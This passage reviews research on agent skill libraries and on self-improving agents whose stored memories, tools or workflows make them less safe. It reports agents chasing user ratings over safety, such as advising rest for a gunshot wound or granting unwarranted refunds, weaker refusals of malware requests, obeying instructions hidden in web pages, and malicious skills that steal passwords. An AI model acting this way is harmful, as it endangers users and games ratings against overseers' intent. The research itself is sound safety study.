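| Tested programs rewritten as text | Read as notes | 39.0% |
| Tested programs | Called as actions | 40.1% |

Most of the improvement remained when the agent could read the skills but not call them. Agents given programs as notes often tried to call them and failed, and rewriting the programs as text avoided this. Programs therefore helped accuracy mainly because ASI could test them before storing them. Calling them also saved steps.

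The skills partly transferred to real websites. With functions learned on the simulated sites, the agent's success rate rose from 80 to 90 percent on Target, from 40 to 77 percent on Reddit and from 63 to 93 percent on Google Maps, with ten tasks per site. Searching for a product worked on Target, but a function for sorting results did not, because it was written for a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar. The agent usually detected such mismatches and rarely tried the outdated functions.

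*SkillWeaver*, by Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), is closer to Voyager because the agent explores before anyone gives it a task. GPT-4o looks at a website, proposes a new skill to practice and attempts it. If a separately prompted model judges the attempt successful, GPT-4o turns it into a Python function, then tests and debugs the function. The agent repeats this process for 160 rounds on each website. On live websites, the prompt also includes instructions not to create accounts or contact people, so exploration is limited through instructions, as in Voyager.

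| Agent and test | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on WebArena | 22.6% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini on WebArena, with GPT-4o's skills | 9.2% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4o on four live websites | 40.2% | 56.2% |

The second row is a stronger test of portability than AutoGPT was, because the model changed as well. GPT-4o-mini improved by about half but still did worse than GPT-4o without skills. A library can't give a model the ability to choose the right function and use it correctly. Even GPT-4o failed to select a recipe search that fit a request for hamburgers, and in another case it called the right search with a keyword that returned no results.

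### From Voyager to the Ender Dragon

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reports that program libraries spread to web and software agents in 2025, and that many systems moved to packages of written instructions in 2026. The reasons for storing programs have also changed somewhat as models have improved. In SpeedRunner, built by Huang and colleagues, a coding agent searches records of earlier attempts for recurring problems and edits the library. SpeedRunner's most consistent benefit was lower cost. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, the success rate rose from about 67 percent to nearly 100, while the amount of text the model had to generate fell to about an eighth. In the same tests, a version of ASI without its replay check became more expensive as its library grew.

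Agents have become much better at Minecraft since 2023. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the standard Mineflayer library and one paragraph telling them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The researchers provided no curriculum, skill library or strategy. The agents won after 27 hours, in which they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. Voyager had made a diamond tool in one of three runs, and defeating the dragon takes many more steps.

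The comparison is uneven because the four agents made about 24,000 model calls, compared with Voyager's 160 rounds, and played on Easy difficulty. Faldor and colleagues also report only one run. Still, the result shows that a capable model no longer needs people to build Voyager's components for it.

The agents built some of that machinery themselves. They were told in general terms to make reusable tools and keep shared notes, but not which ones, and they kept 42 helper functions available between programs. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a problem with Mineflayer's crafting function, and a helper with the fix appeared in 655 programs, with all four agents using it. This is much more reuse than the studies of Voyager found, but without a comparison run it's impossible to say how much the reuse contributed to the win.

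One helper comes closer to passing the trigger check than any of Voyager's programs. It runs in the background and keeps the character afloat in water without a new decision each time. Nothing suggests that it made the agents value staying alive. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void and died, because emptying the area would reset the fight.

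## Skill files and libraries revised by experience

Running a program shows whether it works, and Voyager stored only programs that had succeeded at least once. Written instructions are harder to check because they have no effect until a model reads and acts on them, but they are easier to write and share. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million such written skills in public collections.

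### What a skill file contains

The common format for these skills comes from Anthropic, which described it in October 2025. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file holds a name, a description and instructions for a particular kind of task, according to the format's documentation (Agent Skills, *What are skills*). The folder can also contain scripts, templates and reference documents.

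Agents load a skill in stages. Anthropic explains that, at startup, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the instructions it receives before any request. It reads the rest of a file only when a task seems to match the description. An agent with 100 skills, each with a 50-word description and 2,000 words of instructions, would start with about 5,000 words, compared with more than 200,000 if it loaded every file in full.

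The description therefore has to state when to use the skill as well as what it does. *Skill-R1* (Vishe, Surana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a skill for working with PDB files, which record protein structures. The skill's description tells the model to use it if the user mentions a .pdb file or asks about protein structure. The instructions and sample code come later in the file, and the model sees them only if the description leads it to read further.

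In *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare skills with options. They define a skill as a condition for when it applies, a policy, a rule for when it ends, and an interface through which other components can call it. The first three correspond to an option's initiation set, policy and stopping rule. They say that a policy without the condition could not "self-select". But the condition in a SKILL.md file is a sentence, and the model reading it decides whether it holds, whereas a hallway option's initiation set is a fixed list of cells where the option can start. A skill's description can also include a recommendation to use the skill, which the list of cells does not, and it stays in the prompt even when the skill is not in use.

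### Three loading errors

An agent can fail to load a skill it needs, load one it doesn't need, or confuse two similar skills. The first error seems the least serious for well-written skills. Li and colleagues recorded how often agents opened the skill files supplied with a task, and concluded that finding the right files was usually not the main obstacle. Many failures came after the agent had opened the right files. However, agents sometimes failed to find skills they had written themselves.

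Evidence on needless loading comes from systems that retrieve skills by similarity of meaning. In *Skill-V*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a second language model check whether each retrieved skill applied to the task, and it rejected 29.6 percent with high confidence. This figure overstates how many unsuitable skills the agent would have loaded, because the system deliberately retrieved twice as many candidates as it needed. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, the agent succeeded 95.3 percent of the time with the full system, 89.1 percent without the second model, and 71.9 percent when it relied on similarity alone.

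Irrelevant skills can also lower an agent's performance. In *SkillComposer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model a library built from other programming problems. The model's success rate on programming-contest problems fell from 79.7 to 78.0 percent, even though it could decline every skill offered. They suggest that unneeded skills may mislead models on easier problems, but their evidence for this is weak. On problems of medium difficulty, agents that started from the library did slightly worse than agents that wrote a new skill for each problem, and on the hardest problems they did slightly better.

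Confusion between similar skills is harder to measure. According to Li's survey, retrieval from an unorganized library can get worse as the library grows. Zhang and colleagues found that merging similar skills raised an agent's score on simulated customer-service tasks by 3.7 points, but merging also makes skills more general, so the improvement may not come from less confusion. Neither result shows how often an agent picks the wrong skill when two have similar descriptions.

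### How much human-written skills help

SkillsBench tests whether skills improve an agent's work. Its 87 tasks come from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and most would take a specialist one to four hours. Each task runs in an isolated software environment, and a fixed program checks the result. Every agent attempts every task three times with human-written skills and three times without.

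The main danger for such a benchmark is that a skill might contain the answer. Li and colleagues required skills to cover a class of problems, and they rejected any that included file names, commands or expected outputs specific to the task. Task instructions never specify which skill to use.

Skills helped all 18 tested combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and files. The average success rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. With skills, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 44.7 percent, well above the 26.9 percent that the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro reached without them. The harness also mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 with skills reached 61.2 percent in Claude Code but 53.1 percent in OpenHands.

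Gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and software engineering, at 9.7 and 11.6. Li and colleagues think skills help most where a model's training covered the relevant procedures poorly. Short skills also worked better than exhaustive ones.

The average probably overstates how much skills would help on an arbitrary task, because the maintainers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. An earlier version of *SkillsBench* (2026), which tested fewer models, found that skills lowered the success rate on 16 of 84 tasks.

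### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills for a task before attempting it. In the February 2026 version, according to Jiang and colleagues, these self-written skills changed the success rate by an average of −1.3 percentage points. The later version, with different tasks and newer models, found larger losses:

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
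|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The records of these runs suggested three causes. The agent sometimes never found the skills it had written, writing them took effort away from the task, and some of them were wrong but written with confidence.

Voyager's library did better because Voyager tested each program in the game before storing it. A SkillsBench agent writes its instructions before it has tried anything, and the checking program runs only after it has submitted its work. The instructions can therefore contain little that the model didn't already know, whereas a human-written skill can bring in outside knowledge. Voyager could also reuse a stored program in many later tasks, while a SkillsBench agent does all the work of writing a skill for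 one task.

Self-written skills can also help. In *SELM*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write one skill in advance and placed it directly in the prompt. The share of SkillsBench tasks that the same model solved rose from 31.5 to 34.5 percent. The agent couldn't overlook the skill, and writing it took nothing away from the task, so the result fits two of the three explanations. The gain was small, and libraries that kept changing in response to results produced larger ones.

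### SELM: a record of what has worked

SELM (Self-Evolving Library Management), from October 2026, improves a skill library without changing the model that uses it. It attaches two numbers to each skill, utility and confidence. Utility tracks how well tasks went when the skill was in the prompt. Confidence is a running count of votes for and against the skill, cast by a language model that reviews the results.

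For each new task, SELM considers the skills in the same category, along with some general ones, and puts the three with the highest scores into the prompt. With the default settings, the score is

score = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × u

After a batch of tasks, SELM updates the utility of every skill it used:

u ← 0.6u + 0.4r̄

where r̄ is the average reward on the tasks for which it retrieved that skill. Suppose skill A has a relevance of 0.8 and a utility of 0.2, and skill B has 0.5 and 0.6. B scores 0.56 and A only 0.44, so SELM prefers B although A fits the task better. If A then appears in a batch where every task succeeds, its utility rises to 0.52 and its score to 0.63, which puts it ahead of B.

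SELM gives the reviewing model only the attempts whose reward differed most from the average utility of the skills in use, since unexpected successes and failures are the most useful for finding the library's errors. The model then proposes to add, edit, delete or vote on skills. SELM tests the changed library on a separate set of tasks and keeps it only if the average score improves. This test measures only task reward, so SELM would also keep a change that improved the score by making the agent less safe.

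Skills with very low utility or no remaining confidence go into a "graveyard", and SELM blocks new skills with the same name. The block applies only to exact names, so the same bad advice could return under a different name.

Hu and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured accuracy on spreadsheet tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete SELM | 56.5% |
| No graveyard | 50.4% |
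| Retrieval by relevance alone | 49.2% |
| No utility score | 46.3% |
| No skills at all | 44.3% |
| No test before accepting changes | 42.5% |

Without the test, the library did slightly worse than no library. A reviewing model that has seen real results can still write bad skills, and the largest difference came from checking the changes.

On SkillsBench, SELM raised the share of tasks that Opus 4.6 solved from 31.5 to 50.7 percent. With a human-written document, the model solved only 36.3 percent, but that single document covered the whole benchmark, whereas Li and colleagues used task-specific skills. SELM was best in most comparisons, although two other methods beat it on questions about US Treasury documents when the model ran in Claude Code.

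SELM's utility score is a crude measure of what a skill contributes. The three skills in a prompt share the same reward, even if the model ignored two of them, and SELM doesn't compare the result with what would have happened without them. A useless skill that appears only with easy tasks will look useful. Hu and colleagues print three ordinary skills from a finished library, which cover saving output (utility 0.43), dates (0.44) and matching data between sheets (0.44). Such similar scores for different advice suggest that utility mostly reflects how hard the tasks were.

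### Skill-V: a skill as a claim that can fail

Skill-V, also from October 2026, stores each skill's advice with a set of observable criteria for following it properly, such as required steps and forbidden actions. This implies that an attempt that meets the criteria should succeed.

After an attempt, the system checks the recorded actions and observations against the criteria of every skill that applies. It ignores the model's stated reasoning, so a step that the model planned but never took doesn't count. The attempt passes if it meets at least 70 percent of the criteria by weight and breaks none of those marked as essential. The criteria may be too loose if an attempt passes them but fails the task, and too strict if it fails them but completes the task.

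One skill in ALFWorld is an instruction to keep count of the objects needed. When a task required two objects, the agent collected only one and failed, but the attempt still met the skill's criteria. A language model then proposed a new criterion that counts distinct objects. Another skill is an instruction to avoid repeating actions. Under its original criteria, any two identical actions in a row counted as a loop, but the limit was raised to three after a successful attempt included such a pair.

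Before accepting a revision, Skill-V replays earlier attempts and compares the old and new criteria on three measures: how often they disagree with the outcome, how many successes they reject, and how well they separate successes from failures overall. The revision becomes the next version if it is no worse on any measure and doesn't change the skill's basic intent. The system accepted ten revisions with these rules, compared with 46 without them, nine of which made at least one measure worse.

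The revised rule about repeated actions was no worse than the original, but it still rejected two thirds of successful attempts. An agent may succeed despite some wasted steps, so success is weak evidence about the rule. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from the outcome of a whole attempt which skill caused it. Their system also can't delete a bad skill and can only narrow the conditions under which the skill applies.

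Skill-V's finished ALFWorld library had about 200 entries. Skill1, a competing method that filled its library to a limit of 5,000, succeeded in 97.5 percent of ALFWorld tasks, slightly more than Skill-V's 95.3. Skill-V did better on WebShop, a simulated online store, with 85.9 percent compared with Skill1's 82.9.

In Skill-V's tests on ALFWorld, adding skills without revising them gave 68.8 percent, less than the 73.4 percent for a library that never changed. Skill-V also trains the model that uses the skills, and an agent with a worse library practices with worse advice. The gap therefore includes differences in what the model learned, which makes it weaker evidence for revision than it appears.

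### Training the model that uses the skills

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRL*, developed the approach that Skill-V builds on. The agent is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and OpenAI's o3 acts as its teacher:

1. The agent attempts tasks, and o3 turns successes into strategies and failures into short lessons.
2. Each becomes a skill with a name, a principle and a note on when to apply it.
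3. The agent learns from o3's demonstrations of how to use the skills.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent further while it has skills in its prompt.
5. After each round of validation, o3 studies the failures in weak categories and adds or refines skills.

The third step exists because an unchanged model gains little from skills in its prompt. During reinforcement learning, the prompt always includes the general skills, plus up to six specific ones retrieved by similarity.

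The learning algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has the agent attempt each task several times and compares the results. An attempt with reward R receives the advantage

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The algorithm makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

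| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without skills | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| SkillRL | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| Skill-V | 95.3% | 85.9% |

Xia and colleagues took the result for plain GRPO from another paper. Their own agent had also learned from o3's demonstrations, which could account for part of the 12-point difference on ALFWorld. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) makes the general point that rewards for completing tasks can't distinguish better skills from a better model. *SkillForge* (2026), which also trains a model alongside its library, offers some evidence that the library matters. It reports that success on ALFWorld fell from 87.9 to 79.3 percent without the stored skills, and to 77.9 percent when the agent couldn't call skills explicitly.

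### Training the model that writes the skills

Skill-R1 trains a skill editor and leaves the model that does the tasks unchanged. GPT-4o-mini attempts a task several times with a skill in its prompt, and a checker scores the attempts. The editor, a small Qwen model, reads the results and rewrites the skill, and GPT-4o-mini tries again. This approach also works with models whose weights are private.

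For round g of this process, the advantage of an attempt with reward r is

A = (r − r̄_g) + λ(r̄_g − r̄_{g−1})

where r̄_g is the average reward in the round and λ sets how much improvement counts. The first term compares attempts made with the same skill, and the second compares the new skill with the previous one. If the average rises from 0.25 to 0.5, every attempt in the new round receives an extra 0.25λ.

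Only the second term carries much information about the editor's work. All the attempts in a round use the same skill, so the credit or blame from each goes to the same piece of writing. Their differences from the average add up to zero, so they cancel unless the algorithm's limit on the size of an update interferes. The editor therefore learns mainly from whether a revision did better than the version before it.

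| Method | GAIA | WebWalker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without skills | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Editor trained with ordinary GRPO | 29.7% | 22.0% |
| Repeated revision, untrained editor | 30.9% | 19.0% |
| Repeated revision, trained editor | 41.8% | 26.0% |

GAIA questions require several steps and sources, and WebWalker requires following links through websites. The first row is a poor baseline for measuring the value of skills, because the other systems received verified results on the same question and could try again. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, with training the editor adding about 11 points on GAIA and 7 on WebWalker.

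The original PDB skill was a broad reference guide. The trained editor kept the guide's working code and added checks for problems such as missing files, while the untrained editor removed the code and rewrote the skill around incidental details of the attempts it had seen.

SkillComposer also trains a model to write skills, but it doesn't need verified answers when in use. It can create a skill from a recorded attempt, merge two similar skills, and improve a skill after it has been used. For training examples, Zhang and colleagues generated many candidate skills and kept only those that raised the success rate by at least 40 percentage points. Skills written by a trained 4-billion-parameter model raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 83.5 to 88.0 percent on customer-service tasks and from 79.7 to 83.1 percent on programming problems. These scores are somewhat optimistic because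 Zhang and colleagues report the best round of revision in each setting.

They also tested whether revising a skill is better than trying again. After five rounds on the programming problems, a small model had solved 73.7 percent with revision and 69.7 percent with independent attempts. Skill-R1's results don't include this comparison, and the difference between their first and last rows is much larger than four points.

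### Does success make a skill stronger?

To pass the reinforcement check, a skill must become likelier to activate after success. These systems differ in what success strengthens:

| System | What success makes more likely |
|---|---|
| SELM | Retrieving the skill for similar tasks |
| Skill-V | The actions that led to success, with the skill in the prompt |
| SkillRL | The actions that led to success, with the skill in the prompt |
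| Skill-R1 | Revisions like the one that improved results |

SELM comes closest to passing. Its update can be written as u ← u + 0.4(r̄ − u), which has the same form as the update for Q(s,o) but without an estimate of later reward. Skills that have accompanied success score higher, so they enter the prompt more often when a suitable task appears. This is how a shard is supposed to gain strength. Voyager's programs had no similar mechanism.

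In Skill-V and SkillRL, reward mainly changes how the model acts once it has a skill. Both still retrieve skills by meaning, and Skill-V also considers whether the skill applies. Skill-V can revise its criteria for when a skill applies based on outcomes, but a success that fits the criteria doesn't change them. This is more like learning an option's initiation set than increasing the tendency to choose that option.

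SELM's skills also lack much of what would make them shards of value. The system scores all of them by the same task reward, so a skill about dates gains strength when it is present during a successful spreadsheet task, but its score doesn't represent dates as worth pursuing. The system also retrieves skills after someone has set the task, so a strong skill can affect how the agent does the work but can't make the agent look for work that would use the skill.

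SELM also assigns credit less precisely than shard theory requires. In Pope and Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led the baby to the juice. SELM credits a file for being in the prompt, whether or not the model followed it. If someone set the weight on utility to zero, every skill's history would stop affecting retrieval at once. A defender of the shard interpretation could reply that it doesn't matter where an agent stores its tendencies, and that brain damage can erase them too. That reply is partly convincing, but it makes the shard a combination of file, score and retrieval rule, and the file alone is still a competence.

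Skill files can contain aims as well as competences because they are text. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in an agent marketplace, where they stole passwords and cryptocurrency. A skill like this can introduce a purpose that the user never chose. That purpose comes from the skill's author rather than from any reward in the agent's own history.

### Removing the files after training

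In SELM and Skill-R1, the model that does the tasks never changes. Deleting a skill file therefore removes any tendency it produced, although Skill-R1's editor might write something similar again. SkillRL and Skill-V change the model's weights, so a tendency that came from a skill file could become part of them and remain after the file is deleted.

Ma and colleagues ran a useful test of this. They took the fully trained Skill-V model, kept its weights fixed and changed only the library:

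| Skills available | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| None | 78.59% |
| The library from before training | 88.99% |
| The final library | 95.30% |

The model still scored 78.59 percent without any files, so a lot of what it learned was in the weights. But plain GRPO reached 77.6 percent without ever using skills. Training with a library seems to have left the model little better at the game than training without one, and most of the library's benefit disappeared when the files were removed. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained differently. The drop may also be partly due to the unfamiliar prompt, since the model had practiced with skills in it.

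An overall success rate can't show whether a particular tendency survived the removal of a skill. An agent might keep counting its objects after losing the skill with that instruction, but fail for some other reason. A test would have to remove only that skill and compare how often the agent still counts with how often a model that never had the skill does. Even if the agent counted more often, that wouldn't show that it cared about the count, because counting could be a habit that remained useful.

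Some methods deliberately move skills into a model's weights. Li's survey lists SKILL0 and SkillsCrafter, which store skills in adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model. The agent then has no file to find, which avoids the loading errors that can occur when skills are stored in files with descriptions. But adapters are harder to study than skill files. People can't read an adapter, correct its wording or give it to a different kind of model, and according to Li the only way to check what it does is to test the model's behavior.

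## When stored experience changes what an agent pursues

The programs and skill files in a library mostly affect how an agent does a task it has been given. Some agents also keep records of their past actions and the ratings those actions earned, and these records might change which outcome the agent pursues. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in agents that improve through use. They call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution."

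The study covers four parts of an agent that can change: the model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the sequence of model calls that produces an answer. Changes to any of the four could make an agent less safe. After a small coding model trained on problems it had written for itself, the share of requests for malicious software that it refused fell from 31.3 to 0.6 percent. In the workflow experiment, an automatic search for better coding performance produced a workflow that writes three answers and picks one. Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and in one example the picking step chose the most harmful answer because it was the most complete.

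### Bug fixes and refusals

SE-Agent, a coding agent, distills strategies from its past attempts. Shao and colleagues ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 real software problems. They then added the accumulated strategies and memories to the model's prompt and gave the model 160 requests for malicious software. GPT-4o graded the replies.

| Version | Malicious requests refused | Malicious requests fulfilled | Software problems solved |
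|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% | 46% |
| With memory | 54.4% | 20.6% | 60% |
| With memory and a warning | 66.9% | 13.1% | 60% |

The memories came from ordinary software work, so they probably added little to the model's ability to write malware. They mainly made it more willing to try. They also made it better at its intended job, so a developer who looked only at performance would have kept them.

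However, the comparison is flawed because only the prompt with memories included an instruction to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the current task. That instruction could account for some of the drop. Refusal rates seem sensitive to the setup, since in two other experiments Qwen2.5-72B refused 36.3 and 46.3 percent of the same requests before it had stored anything.

### A gunshot wound and a satisfaction score

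The second memory experiment used the prompt format of AgentNet, a system that shows an agent its relevant past successes and failures. In one case the agent is a health adviser, and its prompt defines a successful conversation as one the user rates at least 90 out of 100. According to its memory, reassuring users and suggesting lifestyle changes succeeded 99 percent of the time, with an average rating of 97, while sending them to the emergency room succeeded 1 percent of the time, with an average rating of 5. One record describes a user with chest tightness who went to the emergency room on the agent's advice, learned that the cause was a panic attack, and rated the conversation 2.

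A user then reported a bullet wound to the chest. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested finding a comfortable place to rest, breathing deeply and drinking enough water. It cited the target of 90 and the poor record of emergency referrals as its reasons.

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 such cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and tested seven models. When the memory section contained only a note that there was no memory yet, none of the models gave an unsafe response. With the memories, 71.8 percent of responses were unsafe on average. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5 failed 14.

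It isn't clear that the memories changed what the models were aiming for, since the target of 90 was in the prompt with or without them. Without memories, nothing suggests that good medical advice will get a bad rating, so the same answer serves both the rating and the user's safety, much as the coin and the end of the level coincided in CoinRun. The memories link good advice to bad ratings, so the models have to choose between the rating and the user's safety. The memories may have changed only the models' beliefs about what earns a high rating, and so revealed a priority they already had under this prompt. A clearer test would keep the memories and remove the target.

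A longer simulation comes closer to this. A customer service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B started with no memories and dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds. Its prompt told it to put customer satisfaction first but set no target score. The agent's behavior on ten test questions was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then offered refunds whatever the customer had asked. The rewarded action became more likely in later situations, as shard theory would predict, although no weights changed. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) also reports that agents drifted away from their trained constraints when breaking them repeatedly earned high rewards.

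In both AgentNet experiments, the researchers had a lot of control over what the agent would learn. They wrote the 40 sets of memories by hand and gave them very lopsided success rates. The one rating prompt the paper prints is for a simulated drone buyer who gives high scores only to sellers who lie. The results are good evidence of what agents do when their records favor a bad action, but they don't show how often real records favor one.

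### Tools reused in the wrong place

In the tool experiment, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a reusable tool, such as a function that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second was similar but had a hidden hazard, such as an archive containing a file path that leads outside the folder. Across eight models, agents handled 65.5 percent of the second tasks unsafely. In about half of these failures the stored tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check.

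These figures lack a baseline, so it is unclear whether an agent writing new code for the second task would have made the same mistakes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the experiment with 11 newer models and found failure rates of 24 to 56 percent. They report a rate of zero before the agents had any stored tools, but it had to be zero because their measure counts only failures that involve reusing a stored tool.

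The tool results are also weaker evidence of changed aims. In one example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can identify patients. The agent reused a tool on a kind of data it didn't work for, and nothing suggests that the agent had started to give privacy less weight. Similarly, agents adopted outside code with malicious parts hidden in it, and even the most careful model did so more than 90 percent of the time. The most likely explanation is that they failed to detect the danger.

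### Precedent, dilution or an existing tendency

There are at least three possible explanations for the memory results. The model may imitate the precedents in its memory. The added text may dilute the model's safety instructions. Or the model may already tend toward the bad behavior, and the memory makes it easier to act on that tendency.

Replacing selected memory entries would test whether an agent is imitating them. If an agent offers needless refunds because its memory contains refunds that earned high ratings, replacing only those entries with others of the same length should stop it. Deleting the whole memory is less informative because it removes both the precedents and the extra text, and either could have caused the behavior.

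Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, varied the precedents by adding entries to the agents' memory. They first let agents accumulate experience from harmless web and household tasks, without changing any weights. All seven models then carried out more harmful requests on all three tests. GPT-4o, for example, completed 50 of 100 harmful browser tasks, up from 37. When the memory also included refusals of harmful tasks, agents complied with fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless ones. Agents seem to become more likely to do whatever the entries show, whether acting or refusing, which fits imitation well.

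The precedents can be very general. In one household example, the agent retrieved advice to activate key components, locate objects and break tasks into steps. It then planned to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. None of the retrieved entries mentioned candles, so the agent may have gained little more from them than a tendency to proceed with the task.

Shuffling can isolate the effect of dilution if it breaks up the content. For example, randomly reassigning the ratings among the remembered actions would remove the lesson but keep the length and vocabulary the same. If the agent still behaved badly, dilution would be the better explanation. In a related control, Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with an equally long elaboration of the agent's instructions. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that five models carried out.

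| Prompt | Browser tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 41.2% | 23.3% |
| With experience | 53.4% | 29.9% |
| With padding of equal length | 42.6% | 22.7% |

Length alone therefore had almost no effect. The control slightly favors the imitation hypothesis, because elaborating on the instructions may have reinforced them. But *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used neutral memories as its baseline and reached a similar conclusion. The researchers stored signs of a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about cost, and gave agents tasks where these were irrelevant. The agents chose worse tool settings in 38 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 12 percent with neutral memories. Of these results, this is perhaps the closest to a changed aim, since a preference from one context influenced decisions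 in another. However, the scenarios were a stress test that the researchers had refined repeatedly.

Shuffling only the order of the entries is less useful for this purpose. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested office assistants on fixed questions as their memories of routine work grew. Violations caused by memory became more common, and tests with past interactions in random order suggested that content mattered more than order. But reordering a memory doesn't shorten it, so the result is compatible with dilution. The researchers propose dilution as one of two causes in agents that operate a user's computer. Many of the office assistants' violations were mistakes about what information to share, such as putting one patient's details in a reply to another, and didn't require any new aim.

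Giving the same entries to other models would test for an existing tendency. If the entries produce the behavior by themselves, most models should respond to them similarly. If they only bring out something already in the model, the effect should vary by model. Zhao and colleagues found a simple version of the second possibility when they examined cases where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On average, in about 9 percent of the browser cases and 27 percent of the household cases, the experience had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. Without it, the agent had failed for technical reasons, so some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence.

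### Newer models and reminders

Liu and colleagues, who work at the same laboratory as several of the original researchers, repeated the AgentNet experiment with their 11 newer models. Averaging their results gives the following rates of unsafe responses:

| Scenario | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
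| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

In sales, the newer models often acted unsafely before they had any memories, so an existing tendency explains much of that result. In customer service, they almost never acted unsafely without memories, so the memories account for nearly all of the unsafe behavior there.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, with no unsafe responses in any scenario. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had failed 23 of 40 cases in one run of the original study. Memories that favor a bad action therefore do not produce it in every model. But in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, ordinary task experience raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance with harmful browser requests from 17 to 23 percent, and with harmful household requests from 30 to 39 percent. Acting safely may be easier when ratings obviously conflict with safety than when experience generally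 pushes a model to finish the task.

The reminders helped unevenly. In sales, one cut GPT-5.2's unsafe responses from 100 percent to zero, but two other models got worse. In customer service, GPT-5.2's rate stayed at 100 percent. Shao and colleagues had earlier told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. This reduced unsafe responses in the AgentNet cases from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. It also restored a little over a quarter of SE-Agent's lost refusals without reducing the number of software problems SE-Agent solved. If dilution were the whole problem, a fresh instruction next to the memories would probably have worked better.

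Their remedies for the other pathways were also partial. One self-trained model's rate of safe responses had fallen from 64 to 59.5 percent, and additional safety training raised it to 62.75 percent. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow's picking step raised refusals only from 5.6 to 13.1 percent. They recommend scanning each new tool for weaknesses and checking it again before reuse in a new setting, but they did not test this.

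Stored experience can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, during which they could edit the file containing their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's edited file to four different models. All four became less likely to obey instructions hidden in web pages. The largest drop was in Qwen3-32B, from 53 to 33 percent. About a third of the most popular posts on the site were about safety, which probably explains why the models became safer. The evidence is weak because there were only 30 test cases, and two of the four models improved by a single case.

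## Testing whether a learned unit is a motive or a competence

An agent that always walks from one of the four rooms to the north hallway may do so for several reasons. A selector may have called a skill for reaching the hallway, which makes the skill a competence. The room may trigger a familiar series of moves, which is a habit. Or the agent may have an outcome-directed tendency, heading for the hallway without being asked and looking for another way if the usual one fails. The walk looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires changing something and observing what the agent does next.

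### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists who study animal learning separate habits from goal-directed actions with a test called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters let it eat the pellets away from the lever and then make it ill, until it refuses them. They return the rat to the lever and count its presses. It should now press less if it was pressing to get the pellets, but if pressing had become a habit, the lever will still trigger it. Rats often press less after short training but carry on after very long training.

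The lever delivers no pellets during the final count. Otherwise the rat could learn from each pellet that pressing now has an unpleasant result, and even a habit would fade.

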